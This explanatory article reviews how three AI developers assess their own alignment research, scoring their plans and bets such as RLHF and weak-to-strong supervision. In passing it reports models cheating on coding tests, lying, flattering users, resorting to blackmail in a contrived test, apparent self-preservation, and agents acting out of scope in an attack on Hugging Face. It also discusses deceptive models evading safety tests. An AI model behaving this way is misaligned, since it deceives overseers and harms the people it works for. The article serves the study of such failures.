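# How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI review their own alignment research

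## What these reviews are and who writes them

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the three leading developers of large AI models, each employ researchers who study how to keep these models from doing serious harm. These researchers occasionally publish self-reviews, accounts of their own work that cover what they tried, what they gave up and what they plan to do next.

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) review two years of work by Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.) In 2024 the team's interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models to explain their behavior, concentrated on sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate features. They then tried sparse autoencoders on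 a variety of practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of their effort elsewhere.

The admission takes up one sentence of a long post. Two years earlier, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) had listed interpretability as one of the team's three "big bets". The team had also just released autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's open models so that academics could build on them. An outsider could reasonably have taken this for confidence, and it took an insider to report that the confidence had gone.

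### Alignment, bets and theories of change

These teams work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations unlike its training. Those unfamiliar situations are the hard part, because a model can behave well on everything its developers thought to test and still do something they didn't intend on a task nobody tried.

The standard technique in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they judge well. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, reports that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to those of an ordinary model 100 times larger. The extra training used about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than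 2% of the computing used in the original training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time.

Leike and his co-authors also wrote that they did not expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI, because it assumes that people can tell good work from bad. People struggle to find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and a model trained on their approval may learn to tell them what they want to hear. Several projects that the companies have since reviewed were attempts to get around this problem.

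Each such project is a research bet, a line of work that a team chooses because it expects the work to reduce risk, based on assumptions that can turn out false. The companies use the word "bet" themselves. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever called their new team the company's "chief basic research bet". Google DeepMind's other two big bets of 2024 were amplified oversight, which tries to help weaker judges supervise stronger models, and frontier safety, which includes testing whether a model is capable of catastrophic harm.

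A theory of change is the stated series of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to make AI safer. Shah and Farquhar give one for their team's recent decision to work on aligning current Gemini models, which it used to avoid. They think today's models probably resemble the future ones that will greatly speed up AI research. If so, methods that align today's models have a good chance of working on those later models too, and a team that gets its methods into Gemini now is also helping to align them. Any of these steps can fail, and a review is most useful when the reviewers can identify which one did.

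### Six kinds of document

A plan sets out in advance what a team will do and why. OpenAI's 2022 post is an early example, and its list of limitations is the most useful part for later readers. Leike and his co-authors conceded that OpenAI was underinvesting in interpretability, and that a model good enough to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it had been aligned first. Reviewers need a plan to measure the outcome against, though a plan isn't itself a review.

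Summaries of recent work cover everything a team has done over some period, topic by topic. The two Google DeepMind posts are the main examples. They mostly list the work, with occasional verdicts, some of them blunt. In the 2024 post, the team discussed its study of "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts doing well on new data long after it has mastered its training data. The team had hoped that understanding how training works would lead to better safety methods. It wrote that this hope had "mostly not panned out" and decided to do no more work in that area.

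A graded retrospective is stricter, because the authors return to goals they published earlier and mark each one. Anthropic comes closest to this with the progress updates on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with dates. Graded retrospectives are hard to write because the goals have to be precise enough that a miss would be clear.

A negative-result report describes a method that did not do what its authors hoped. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published one on sparse autoencoders in 2025, and Shah and Farquhar gave the short version in a single sentence in July 2026. A full report matters because a method can fail for mundane reasons, such as a poor choice of test, and other researchers need the details of the experiments to judge whether that happened.

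Some reviews start from something a model did. Shah and Farquhar describe small-scale investigations of suspicious behavior, which they call model forensics, to find out whether a model had bad intentions or the behavior had a more ordinary cause. In one case, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and the researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions. Reviews after real incidents, where a system has done damage outside a test, also look for the cause of the behavior, but the company has more at stake.

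The last kind of review is the personal post, which members of staff write under their own names. When OpenAI opened a blog for its alignment research, an employee announced it on the forum LessWrong, "speaking purely personally". In that post, *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, Bashkansky (2025) wrote that on joining the company's Alignment team that January she had found more safety research than she expected, much of it with nowhere to go because it was too short or informal for the main company blog. Staff also give their own views in interviews, and Shah made two claims in one that a company seems unlikely to make officially. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that no particularly compelling argument shows that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's, but that he finds the possibility plausible enough to justify a lot of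 effort.

Personal and company writing are not always clearly separated. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* lists a signed personal essay by Jakub Pachocki on its front page, among what the company labels informal updates from its team. In the essay, he calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

### The teams

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team describes itself as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, meaning risks on the scale of human extinction. In 2024 it was split into AGI Alignment, which contained the interpretability and oversight researchers, and Frontier Safety, which tested for dangerous capabilities and managed the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for managing severe risks. Shah and colleagues reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024.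 It then had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted. It belonged to a larger safety organization under Anca Dragan, which also included the people who do safety training for the current Gemini models.

By July 2026 the Frontier Safety work had spread to many other teams across Google, but the authorship of the summaries had barely changed. Shah, who heads the team, and Farquhar signed both. This continuity helps because they remember what each project was for, but it also means they are largely judging their own research choices.

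Anthropic's Alignment Science team studies how to steer and control future powerful AI systems and how to evaluate the risks they pose. A separate Interpretability team posts informal updates in a series called the Transformer Circuits thread, which was the model for Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. In February 2025, Anthropic added a Safeguards Research Team to work on risks that arise after a model's release.

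Most posts on the Alignment Science Blog are research notes and early findings that the team does not think warrant a full publication, but some are self-assessments. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report there on the risk of its own deployed models sabotaging people's work, which it judged "very low but not fully negligible" as of that summer. The company reviews its broader commitments in separate documents under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk that dates from September 2023.

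OpenAI's history is the hardest to follow, partly because its teams have such similar names. The 2022 plan came from an alignment team led by Leike. On 5 July 2023 the company announced a new team, Superalignment, and moved researchers from the old alignment team into it. Leike led it with Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. The team had four years to work out how to align systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

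Mission Alignment came next, but it was not a replacement. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced it on 25 September 2024, with Joshua Achiam in charge. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is different from technical research on how models behave. Other outlets blurred this distinction when the team closed. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, linked the team's purpose to the company's AI models, and Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, presented the closure as a sequel to the end of Superalignment.

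The team's closing date is also uncertain. Çıtak, writing on Thursday 12 February 2026, said the team closed on Wednesday and credited Platformer, but Platformer wrote only that OpenAI had disbanded the team "in recent weeks" and moved its seven employees to other teams. Wednesday was more likely the day the news came out. The news can be dated only to February 2026, and the decision may be slightly older.

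Throughout this period, OpenAI also had a technical Alignment team, which Bashkansky joined in January 2025. The team's blog opened on 1 December 2025 with *Hello World*, an unsigned post that compared the blog to a lab notebook for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. The post also named a second group, Safety Systems.

Another dispute followed in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could pose severe or catastrophic risks, and had moved senior staff to other teams. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson denied this and said OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) added the company's response to her own story, *OpenAI preparedness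 team*. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because a group of leaders who each run one risk area under a common head could be described as either a team or what remains of one. The same Financial Times report also said that Achiam was leaving the company, about half a year after he lost his team.

Few of the people who now write OpenAI's reviews made its alignment plans. Leike and Sutskever had both left by the time the alignment blog launched.

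### The main documents

The table lists fourteen documents in order of date. Most of the early entries are plans. Google DeepMind published its full plan only in 2025, two years after Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), and Google (2025) announced the paper on its company blog. One entry from August 2025 is unusual because two companies tested each other's models. The most recent dated entry is *Safety*, from OpenAI's news page.

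| Date | Document | Company | Author | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2022 | *Our approach to alignment research* | OpenAI | Leike, Schulman, Wu | Company website |
| 8 March 2023 | *Core views on AI safety* | Anthropic | The company | Company website |
| 5 July 2023 | *Introducing Superalignment* | OpenAI | Leike, Sutskever | Company website |
| 20 August 2024 | *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* | Google DeepMind | Shah, Farquhar, Dragan | Alignment Forum, later Substack |
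| 2025 | Negative results on sparse autoencoders | Google DeepMind | Interpretability team | Alignment Forum |
| 3 April 2025 | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Google DeepMind | The company | Paper, with a post on Google's blog |
| April 2025 | *Putting up Bumpers* | Anthropic | Alignment Science staff | Alignment Science Blog |
| August 2025 | *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* | Anthropic, with OpenAI | Anthropic staff | Alignment Science Blog |
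| October 2025 | *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* | Anthropic | Anthropic staff | Alignment Science Blog |
| 1 December 2025 | *Hello World* | OpenAI | Unsigned | Alignment Research Blog |
| 1 December 2025 | *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* | OpenAI employee | Bashkansky | LessWrong |
| July 2026 | *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* | Google DeepMind | Shah, Farquhar | Substack, Alignment Forum |
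| 2026, by November | *An Alien Mind* | OpenAI | Pachocki | Alignment Research Blog |
| 29 October 2026 | *How we detect frontier model misalignment* | OpenAI | The company | Company news page |

Where a review is published gives some idea of its audience. Safety researchers argue in the comments on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, while a company page usually has no comments. In the thread under Bashkansky's announcement, a member of Google DeepMind's alignment team asked what a separate branded website was for. The team member thought its main effect was to attach the company's name to the work and so help its reputation, which was of little use to readers of informal research.

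Dates can also be misleading. The Substack copy of Google DeepMind's 2024 summary is dated October 2024, two months after the original. Some texts also change after publication. A commenter on Bashkansky's post objected that *Hello World* discussed building AI that can improve itself without saying that OpenAI should stop if this could not be done safely. OpenAI staff agreed and added a reference to an earlier statement on the point.

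### Why outsiders read them

A company's research papers report whether a method worked in an experiment, but seldom whether the company then relied on it. A team's releases are no better a guide. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a second set of sparse autoencoders for outside researchers, even though its own team had moved most of its effort to other work.

Much of the work is published late or never. Shah and Farquhar write that most of their oversight group's effort goes into experiments on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides, and that the team has not yet published these experiments. They also say that most of their contribution to safeguards for Google's models is unpublished. Outsiders know that these projects exist, and roughly how large they are, mainly because two of the people in charge chose to mention them.

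The companies have at times treated this kind of reporting as part of their work. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to be "transparent about how well our alignment techniques actually work in practice". In a 2023 footnote, Leike and Sutskever wrote that solving the alignment of superintelligent systems would include producing evidence that convinces other machine-learning and safety researchers that the problem has been solved. *Hello World* claims that empirical study of safety could inform global decisions, such as whether the whole field should slow down. Governments making that decision would rely heavily on what the developers had chosen to report about themselves.

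## The plans of 2022 and 2023 and how to score them

Checking a company's review of its own research requires knowing what the company originally set out to do. For these three companies, the main evidence is a few texts from August 2022 to mid-2023. OpenAI published a short plan, and Anthropic published a long statement of its views. Alignment researchers at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, posted their own thinking on a forum, with a disclaimer that the company had not endorsed it.

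### OpenAI's three pillars

In August 2022 Leike, Schulman and Wu thought that nobody had an alignment method that would keep working however capable models became, and that one would be very hard to find. They chose an aim that OpenAI called more pragmatic, which was to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people and let it take over most of the remaining work. The plan had three parts: human feedback, AI-assisted evaluation, and AI that does alignment research.

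The human-feedback pillar was RLHF, applied to models that paying customers already used. Customers brought varied real tasks, so OpenAI could learn things from them that its own tests missed. For example, some customers found InstructGPT's answers much less creative than those of the original models, which OpenAI had not noticed on public benchmarks.

AI-assisted evaluation was meant for tasks that people cannot judge alone. Its main method was recursive reward modeling, in which developers train models to help people evaluate other models. Leike and his co-authors had already found that people caught 50% more flaws on average in a model's summaries when they read the model's own critical comments on them. The comments also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong.

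The third pillar depended on alignment research being much easier to check than to produce. If so, people could gradually move from doing the research to reviewing what AI systems had done. OpenAI expected that systems with human-level ability only in the relevant fields would be easier to align than general ones. It also thought language models were well suited to the job because they had absorbed a lot about human values from the internet and did not, out of the box, pursue goals of their own in the world.

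OpenAI listed three limitations besides the two already described. An AI assistant could amplify its subtle biases when people relied on it for evaluation. Lessons from InstructGPT might not carry over if AI progress came in sudden jumps. The hardest parts of alignment might have little to do with giving models a good training signal. This last limitation affected the whole plan, since OpenAI was trying to build such a signal.

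### Anthropic's three scenarios

In March 2023 Anthropic declined to predict how hard alignment would be and described three possibilities. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are mostly sufficient. These include RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which an AI applying written principles provides most of a model's training feedback. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence of this and try to get development stopped.

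Anthropic therefore chose a portfolio of research and concentrated on the intermediate cases, where it thought its work would matter most. It listed six directions:

- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into steps people can follow
- scalable oversight
- process-oriented learning
- understanding how models generalize from their training
- testing for dangerous failure modes
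- measuring effects on society

Process-oriented learning rewards a model for following steps that experts understand and approve of, whatever the result. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising path for systems up to and somewhat beyond human level, and that scalable oversight might be the most promising for systems that exceed human abilities.

Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet". If scalable oversight and process-oriented learning both worked well, Anthropic would have models that pass even very hard safety tests. Those models could be safe, or they could be deceptive and know how to behave during a test. Anthropic thought that interpretability might distinguish these cases, though with great difficulty, and that other approaches had almost no chance of doing so.

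The company described its plans as "more like short-term bets" that it would change as it learned more. But it also made two fairly concrete promises. In the near future it would commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if they met safety standards, and it would let an independent organization evaluate their capabilities and safety.

### DeepMind's forum posts

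*DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects the team's posts from that year. Vika is the forum name of team member Victoria Krakovna. For one of the posts, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, the DeepMind researchers reviewed existing threat models, meaning accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They sorted these by technical cause and path to disaster, then looked for one that everyone in the group found plausible. They concluded that alignment researchers may agree with each other more than their arguments suggest.

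A member of the team presented a fuller strategy in a 2023 talk, published as *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*. The team expected AGI to come from scaled-up versions of existing models, fine-tuned with RLHF. It worried most about a mix of specification gaming, where a model satisfies its training objective in a way its designers did not want, and goal misgeneralization, where a model learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behavior in new situations. Together, these failures could produce a model that seeks power and hides that it is doing so.

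The team also thought such a model would arise mainly during RLHF, because RLHF tends to make models more goal-directed. DeepMind's researchers still planned to build on RLHF, which was also OpenAI's main alignment technique.

Their approach divided the work into components and enablers. Components, such as debate and feedback on a model's reasoning process, are parts of an aligned system. Enablers, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, help people find out whether a model has dangerous properties. The researchers said they were less confident than OpenAI that the components would work by default, so they relied more on enablers. They also relied less than OpenAI on AI tools for alignment research, which they mostly expected other people to build.

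The slides listed scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability and capability evaluations as particularly big bets. Shah and his co-authors listed roughly the same three in 2024, under slightly different names. The slides are a poor basis for judging the company, though. The speaker later changed the post's title because some readers had mistaken the post for everything the team had to say about an alignment plan.

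### What critics said at the time

Some of OpenAI's strongest critics praised it for publishing a plan at all. *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, which Rob Bensinger wrote in late 2022, relays a message from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which they saw as a variant of using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, leaving out sensitive details where necessary. They argued that writing a plan makes an organization put its crucial assumptions in one place, so people can spot contradictions and notice when new evidence should change the plan.

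Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, secret or otherwise. Soares guessed that individual researchers had plans, or parts of them, that their organizations had not agreed on. MIRI had not asked the companies before posting. When readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, Rob answered that people should mark MIRI down if its impression proved wrong. MIRI had no plan for solving alignment either, as one of its staff told a commenter. It had concluded in late 2020 that its main research directions were moving too slowly.

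Leike welcomed the criticism. On 5 December 2022 he published a defense of OpenAI's approach in his personal newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Anthropic published its statement three months later, but gave the growing public awareness of AI progress as its reason for writing.

The most useful criticism for scoring the plans came in January 2023. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, a forum post, checked the plan against a common management checklist, which says goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. OpenAI wanted AI that was aligned with human values and followed human intent, but it hadn't defined either term precisely, and nobody had a good way to measure them. It also hadn't said when, or on what evidence, it would move from human feedback to AI-assisted evaluation and then to AI-run research. The post noted that outsiders couldn't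 tell whether the plan was on track, even though OpenAI had promised to be open about how well its techniques worked.

The critic also suspected that OpenAI's alignment work might be a fig leaf, but admitted in the comments that this was very speculative. A commenter suggested, more charitably, that OpenAI had shared what it had so far and was still working on the details. Part of the problem with a vague plan is that it fits both explanations equally well.

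Other critics asked whether OpenAI would commit enough resources to the plan, and whether the plan could stay separate from the race to build more capable models. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum writer counted about 7 researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes Leike's March 2022 admission that AI research in general may already be getting automated by the time an AI system contributes much to alignment research. Such a system could speed up work on more capable models as much as work on alignment.

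### Five steps for scoring a plan

A commenter on MIRI's challenge asked OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them false, and set up a system for checking them and changing course. OpenAI's 2022 plan contained no such system, but outsiders can roughly check the assumptions themselves.

1. State the claim in its original words, and split it up if it contains several. "Interpretability will be useful" is a much weaker claim than "interpretability will show whether a model is deceiving its developers", and a later review can easily slide from one to the other.
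2. Find the deadline. Most of these plans have none, and the main exception is OpenAI's Superalignment project, which Leike, in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), aimed to complete by mid-2027. Where there is no deadline, the score is provisional and should carry a date.
3. Write down what would count as success, preferably before looking at the results. If the plan gives no test, use the nearest measure the authors offered themselves.
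4. Collect the evidence since then. Keep the company's own verdicts apart from other people's measurements, and look for results that count against the claim.
5. Estimate how much of the outcome the company caused.

The last step is the hardest, and reviewers often leave it out. Models might become safer because the whole field learned something, or because better training data helped with everything. A bet can also fail because the company hardly tried it. Little progress with 7 researchers is weaker evidence against a method than little progress with 200.

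Two mistakes can distort the score even when someone follows all five steps. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was easy to foresee. The 2022 statement that language models don't pursue their own goals in the world was a fair description of the models of the time, and it was limited to models "out of the box". It looks careless in 2026 because AI agents now operate computers and carry out research projects. A fair score depends on how much the plan relied on the statement staying true. The plan relied on it somewhat, because it was one reason Leike and his co-authors thought language models were suited to automating alignment research.

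Hindsight can also make scorers too generous. These documents contain many caveats, and anyone who knows which problems later appeared can pick out the matching caveat and call it a prediction. One protection is to check what other informed people expected at the time, and to give a forecast more credit if serious people disagreed with it.

The other difficulty in scoring the plans is that some bets were too vague to fail. Anthropic's three scenarios for how hard alignment will be range from very easy to impossible, so one of them will fit whatever happens. The company also sensibly warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist, which means that good behavior from today's models cannot settle which scenario is real. DeepMind's slides were similarly vague. One commenter thought "mitigating goal misgeneralization" was more a statement of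 the problem than a piece of research.

If no result could count against a bet, it should be marked "can't be scored" rather than counted as a success because nothing has contradicted it. A vague bet often contains a narrower claim that can fail. For example, Anthropic claimed that interpretability could distinguish safe models from deceptive ones, and researchers could test this by deliberately building a deceptive model and seeing whether the method catches it.

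### Scoring the RLHF pillar

The RLHF pillar is a good test of the method, because OpenAI published figures for it and there are now four years of later evidence. OpenAI made three claims about it:

- RLHF already made current models follow people's intentions better, at low cost.
- RLHF would not be enough to align AGI.
- RLHF was a core building block for methods that might be enough, and so was worth perfecting.

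None of these had a deadline, so the score below is as of late 2026.

The claim about current models came with a usable measure, human preference. People preferred InstructGPT to a model 100 times larger. Training InstructGPT took under 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute and about 20,000 hours of feedback. OpenAI's customers also preferred it on average. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) reported that OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for all its customers in January 2022.

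Human preference is an imperfect measure of alignment, however, and the critics disputed whether it measured alignment at all. The S.M.A.R.T. critic argued that a model that fails to follow simple instructions lacks ability, which is a different problem. A commenter replied that training a model to follow instructions is alignment if it already understands them, whereas teaching it to understand them improves its ability. OpenAI's figures don't separate gains in ability from gains in alignment.

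They don't isolate reinforcement learning either. Kahn described InstructGPT's training as two steps. The model first learned to imitate a few tens of thousands of answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Then reviewers chose the better of two answers, and OpenAI used their choices to build an internal reward for the model. Either step could have produced much of the improvement, which matters for the later evidence.

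#### The companies' later verdicts

OpenAI's clearest verdict came on 6 September 2026 from its chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that rewarding aligned behavior during reinforcement learning "can be very effective in the average case" and is a core part of how developers make modern assistants. But he called it potentially brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered and how well the model generalizes from them. His example was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, which followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that were out of scope and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

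The method Pachocki was judging had changed since 2022. An AI now usually does the evaluating, against a written specification or set of principles, so human feedback plays a smaller part than the original name suggests. He also said that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, was significantly better aligned than its predecessor. His admission that the method is brittle is more credible than this claim, because OpenAI has an interest in praising its own product.

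Leike, by then at Anthropic, published his own retrospective, *Alignment is not solved*, in January 2026. Reinforcement learning had become a much bigger part of training since 2022, and he noted that it hadn't been obvious in advance that alignment would hold up under this change. Some of the early models trained with a lot of it worried him: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Still, he wrote in the subtitle that alignment "increasingly looks solvable".

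The 2022 plan warned that models could learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear, and a failure of this kind has also occurred. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames the flattery on training with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

#### Which stage of training does the work?

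In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's researchers tested more directly where a model's safety comes from. They took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data. They gave these models Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning and nothing else, then compared them with the finished products. The tests covered moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also compared the models' responses to 50,000 real user prompts.

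The two sets of models scored very similarly, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, but warned that this might not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. On these tests, reinforcement learning seems to have added little safety. It also seems to have done little harm, which is mildly reassuring given what DeepMind's researchers feared in 2023, though none of these tests would reliably catch a model that was hiding its aims.

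*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), an outside study of a different model, is consistent with this. It measured how often versions of OLMo 3, an open model, gave unsafe answers at different stages of training. OLMo 3 has an Instruct branch, which gives ordinary answers, and a Think branch, which reasons at length before answering.

| Version of OLMo 3 | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers on AILuminate |
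|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Nearly all the improvement had come by the end of SFT. The next stage, direct preference optimization, is a close relative of RLHF that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It raised the unsafe rate in both branches. The researchers caution that the branches differed in their data and objectives, so the comparison can't show why their results differed. OLMo 3 is also much smaller than the companies' flagship models, and its developers may have aimed the later stages at things other than safety.

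A follow-up study at Google DeepMind, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, suggests that reinforcement learning may still affect safety indirectly. The answers a model imitates during SFT often come from another model, the teacher, which may itself have been through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, the model picked up two of Gemini's odd habits, refusing to believe that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. It picked up neither when the answers came from OLMo's original data.

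The researchers then looked at the 734 prompts where one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with OLMo's on just these prompts removed the date confusion, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They still don't know exactly which features of the data carry the habits across, but they concluded that a behavior is easier to pass on once a teacher has it, for instance through reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning may still shape Gemini's safety through the models that wrote its training examples, and comparing an SFT-only model with the finished product would not reveal this.

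#### How much of this did OpenAI cause?

OpenAI deserves a good deal of credit for showing that RLHF worked in a commercial product, and it hoped the results would encourage others to invest. But other companies were already working on RLHF. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic described RLHF as the foundation for Constitutional AI, which had reduced its dependence on human feedback. It also acknowledged an ongoing debate about whether developing RLHF, which also makes money, had really been safety research, and said it believed that it had. A technique that makes products more useful would probably have spread without a safety plan, which reduces the credit any one company can claim for today's better-behaved models.

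#### The score

The 2022 plan's claim about current models held up. RLHF and its descendants are standard, and OpenAI's chief scientist considers them effective on average. However, supervised fine-tuning may deserve more of the credit than the plan gave it.

The forecast that RLHF would not be enough for AGI looks right so far. It deserves some credit, because in 2023 Anthropic considered it possible that RLHF and Constitutional AI would be mostly sufficient. But the real test has not happened. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

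The building-block claim was only partly correct. Developers did build on RLHF, most obviously by replacing human judges with AI, but nobody has perfected it. It still fails in situations unlike those in training, which are the ones that make alignment hard. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models generalize and is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. Overall, the pillar is a partial success, and it mostly achieved what its authors said it could.

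### The other bets

The table lists the other main bets in these texts, with the success condition that each company or team gave. Most of the bets had no deadline. The table omits OpenAI's later bet on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, because that bet came after the 2022 plan. Pachocki describes this monitoring as the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment techniques work.

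| Bet | Where it appears | What would count as success | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted evaluation | OpenAI, 2022 | With AI help, people can judge work that is too hard for them alone, and can tell correct solutions from deceptive ones | None |
| AI that does alignment research | OpenAI, 2022 | A system makes faster and better progress than people and takes over almost all of the intellectual work | None in 2022; mid-2027 for Superalignment's goal of aligning superintelligence |
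| Mechanistic interpretability | Anthropic, 2023 | Researchers can audit a model much as programmers review code, and find what is unsafe or give strong guarantees of safety | None |
| Scalable oversight | Anthropic, 2023 | A small amount of good human supervision becomes a large amount of good AI supervision, enough to train systems beyond human ability safely | None |
| Process-oriented learning | Anthropic, 2023 | Systems up to and somewhat beyond human level are safe, and experts can follow their steps | None |
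| Understanding generalization | Anthropic, 2023 | Researchers can trace a model's outputs back to its training data | None |
| Testing for dangerous failure modes | Anthropic, 2023 | Researchers can predict, from small models, when dangerous tendencies will appear in larger ones | None |
| Public safety commitments and outside evaluation | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic develops models past a capability threshold only if they meet safety standards, and an independent body evaluates them | "In the near future" |
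| Scalable oversight, interpretability and capability evaluations | *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*, 2023 | Researchers notice when training starts to go wrong and steer it toward an aligned model before it produces a dangerous one | None |

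## Helping people supervise models stronger than themselves

Leike and his co-authors warned in 2022 that RLHF depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues wrote in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that typical people could no longer evaluate language models consistently without help.

All three companies are relying on scalable oversight to help people supervise models stronger than themselves. Google DeepMind calls it "amplified oversight", because "scalable" could also mean checking a large number of answers. Shah and colleagues described the aim as supervision close to what a person would give if they completely understood why the AI produced its output. Researchers usually study this by creating an artificial gap in ability between the supervisor and the model, for example by having a small model supervise a large one.

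### Weak models teaching strong ones

OpenAI's Superalignment team did this in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, hoped that a large model would already know most of what it needed, so that a weak supervisor would only have to draw the knowledge out. Their experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
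2. Fine-tune a large model on those labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct answers instead. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap the large model had closed:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model gets 75% after learning from the small one. The large model has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, or 50%. A large model that copied the small model perfectly would recover 0%.

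The team tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and reward modeling (predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer). On the language benchmarks, the largest model recovered a median of about 25% of the gap when the smallest one supervised it. The researchers then changed the training to reinforce the large model's confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels, and recovery rose to nearly 80%. In the made-up example, accuracy would rise from 67.5% to 84%.

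The large models did much worse at reward modeling. Without extra methods, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This result matters most for the 2022 plan, because RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, and described their methods as proofs of concept that they did not recommend deploying.

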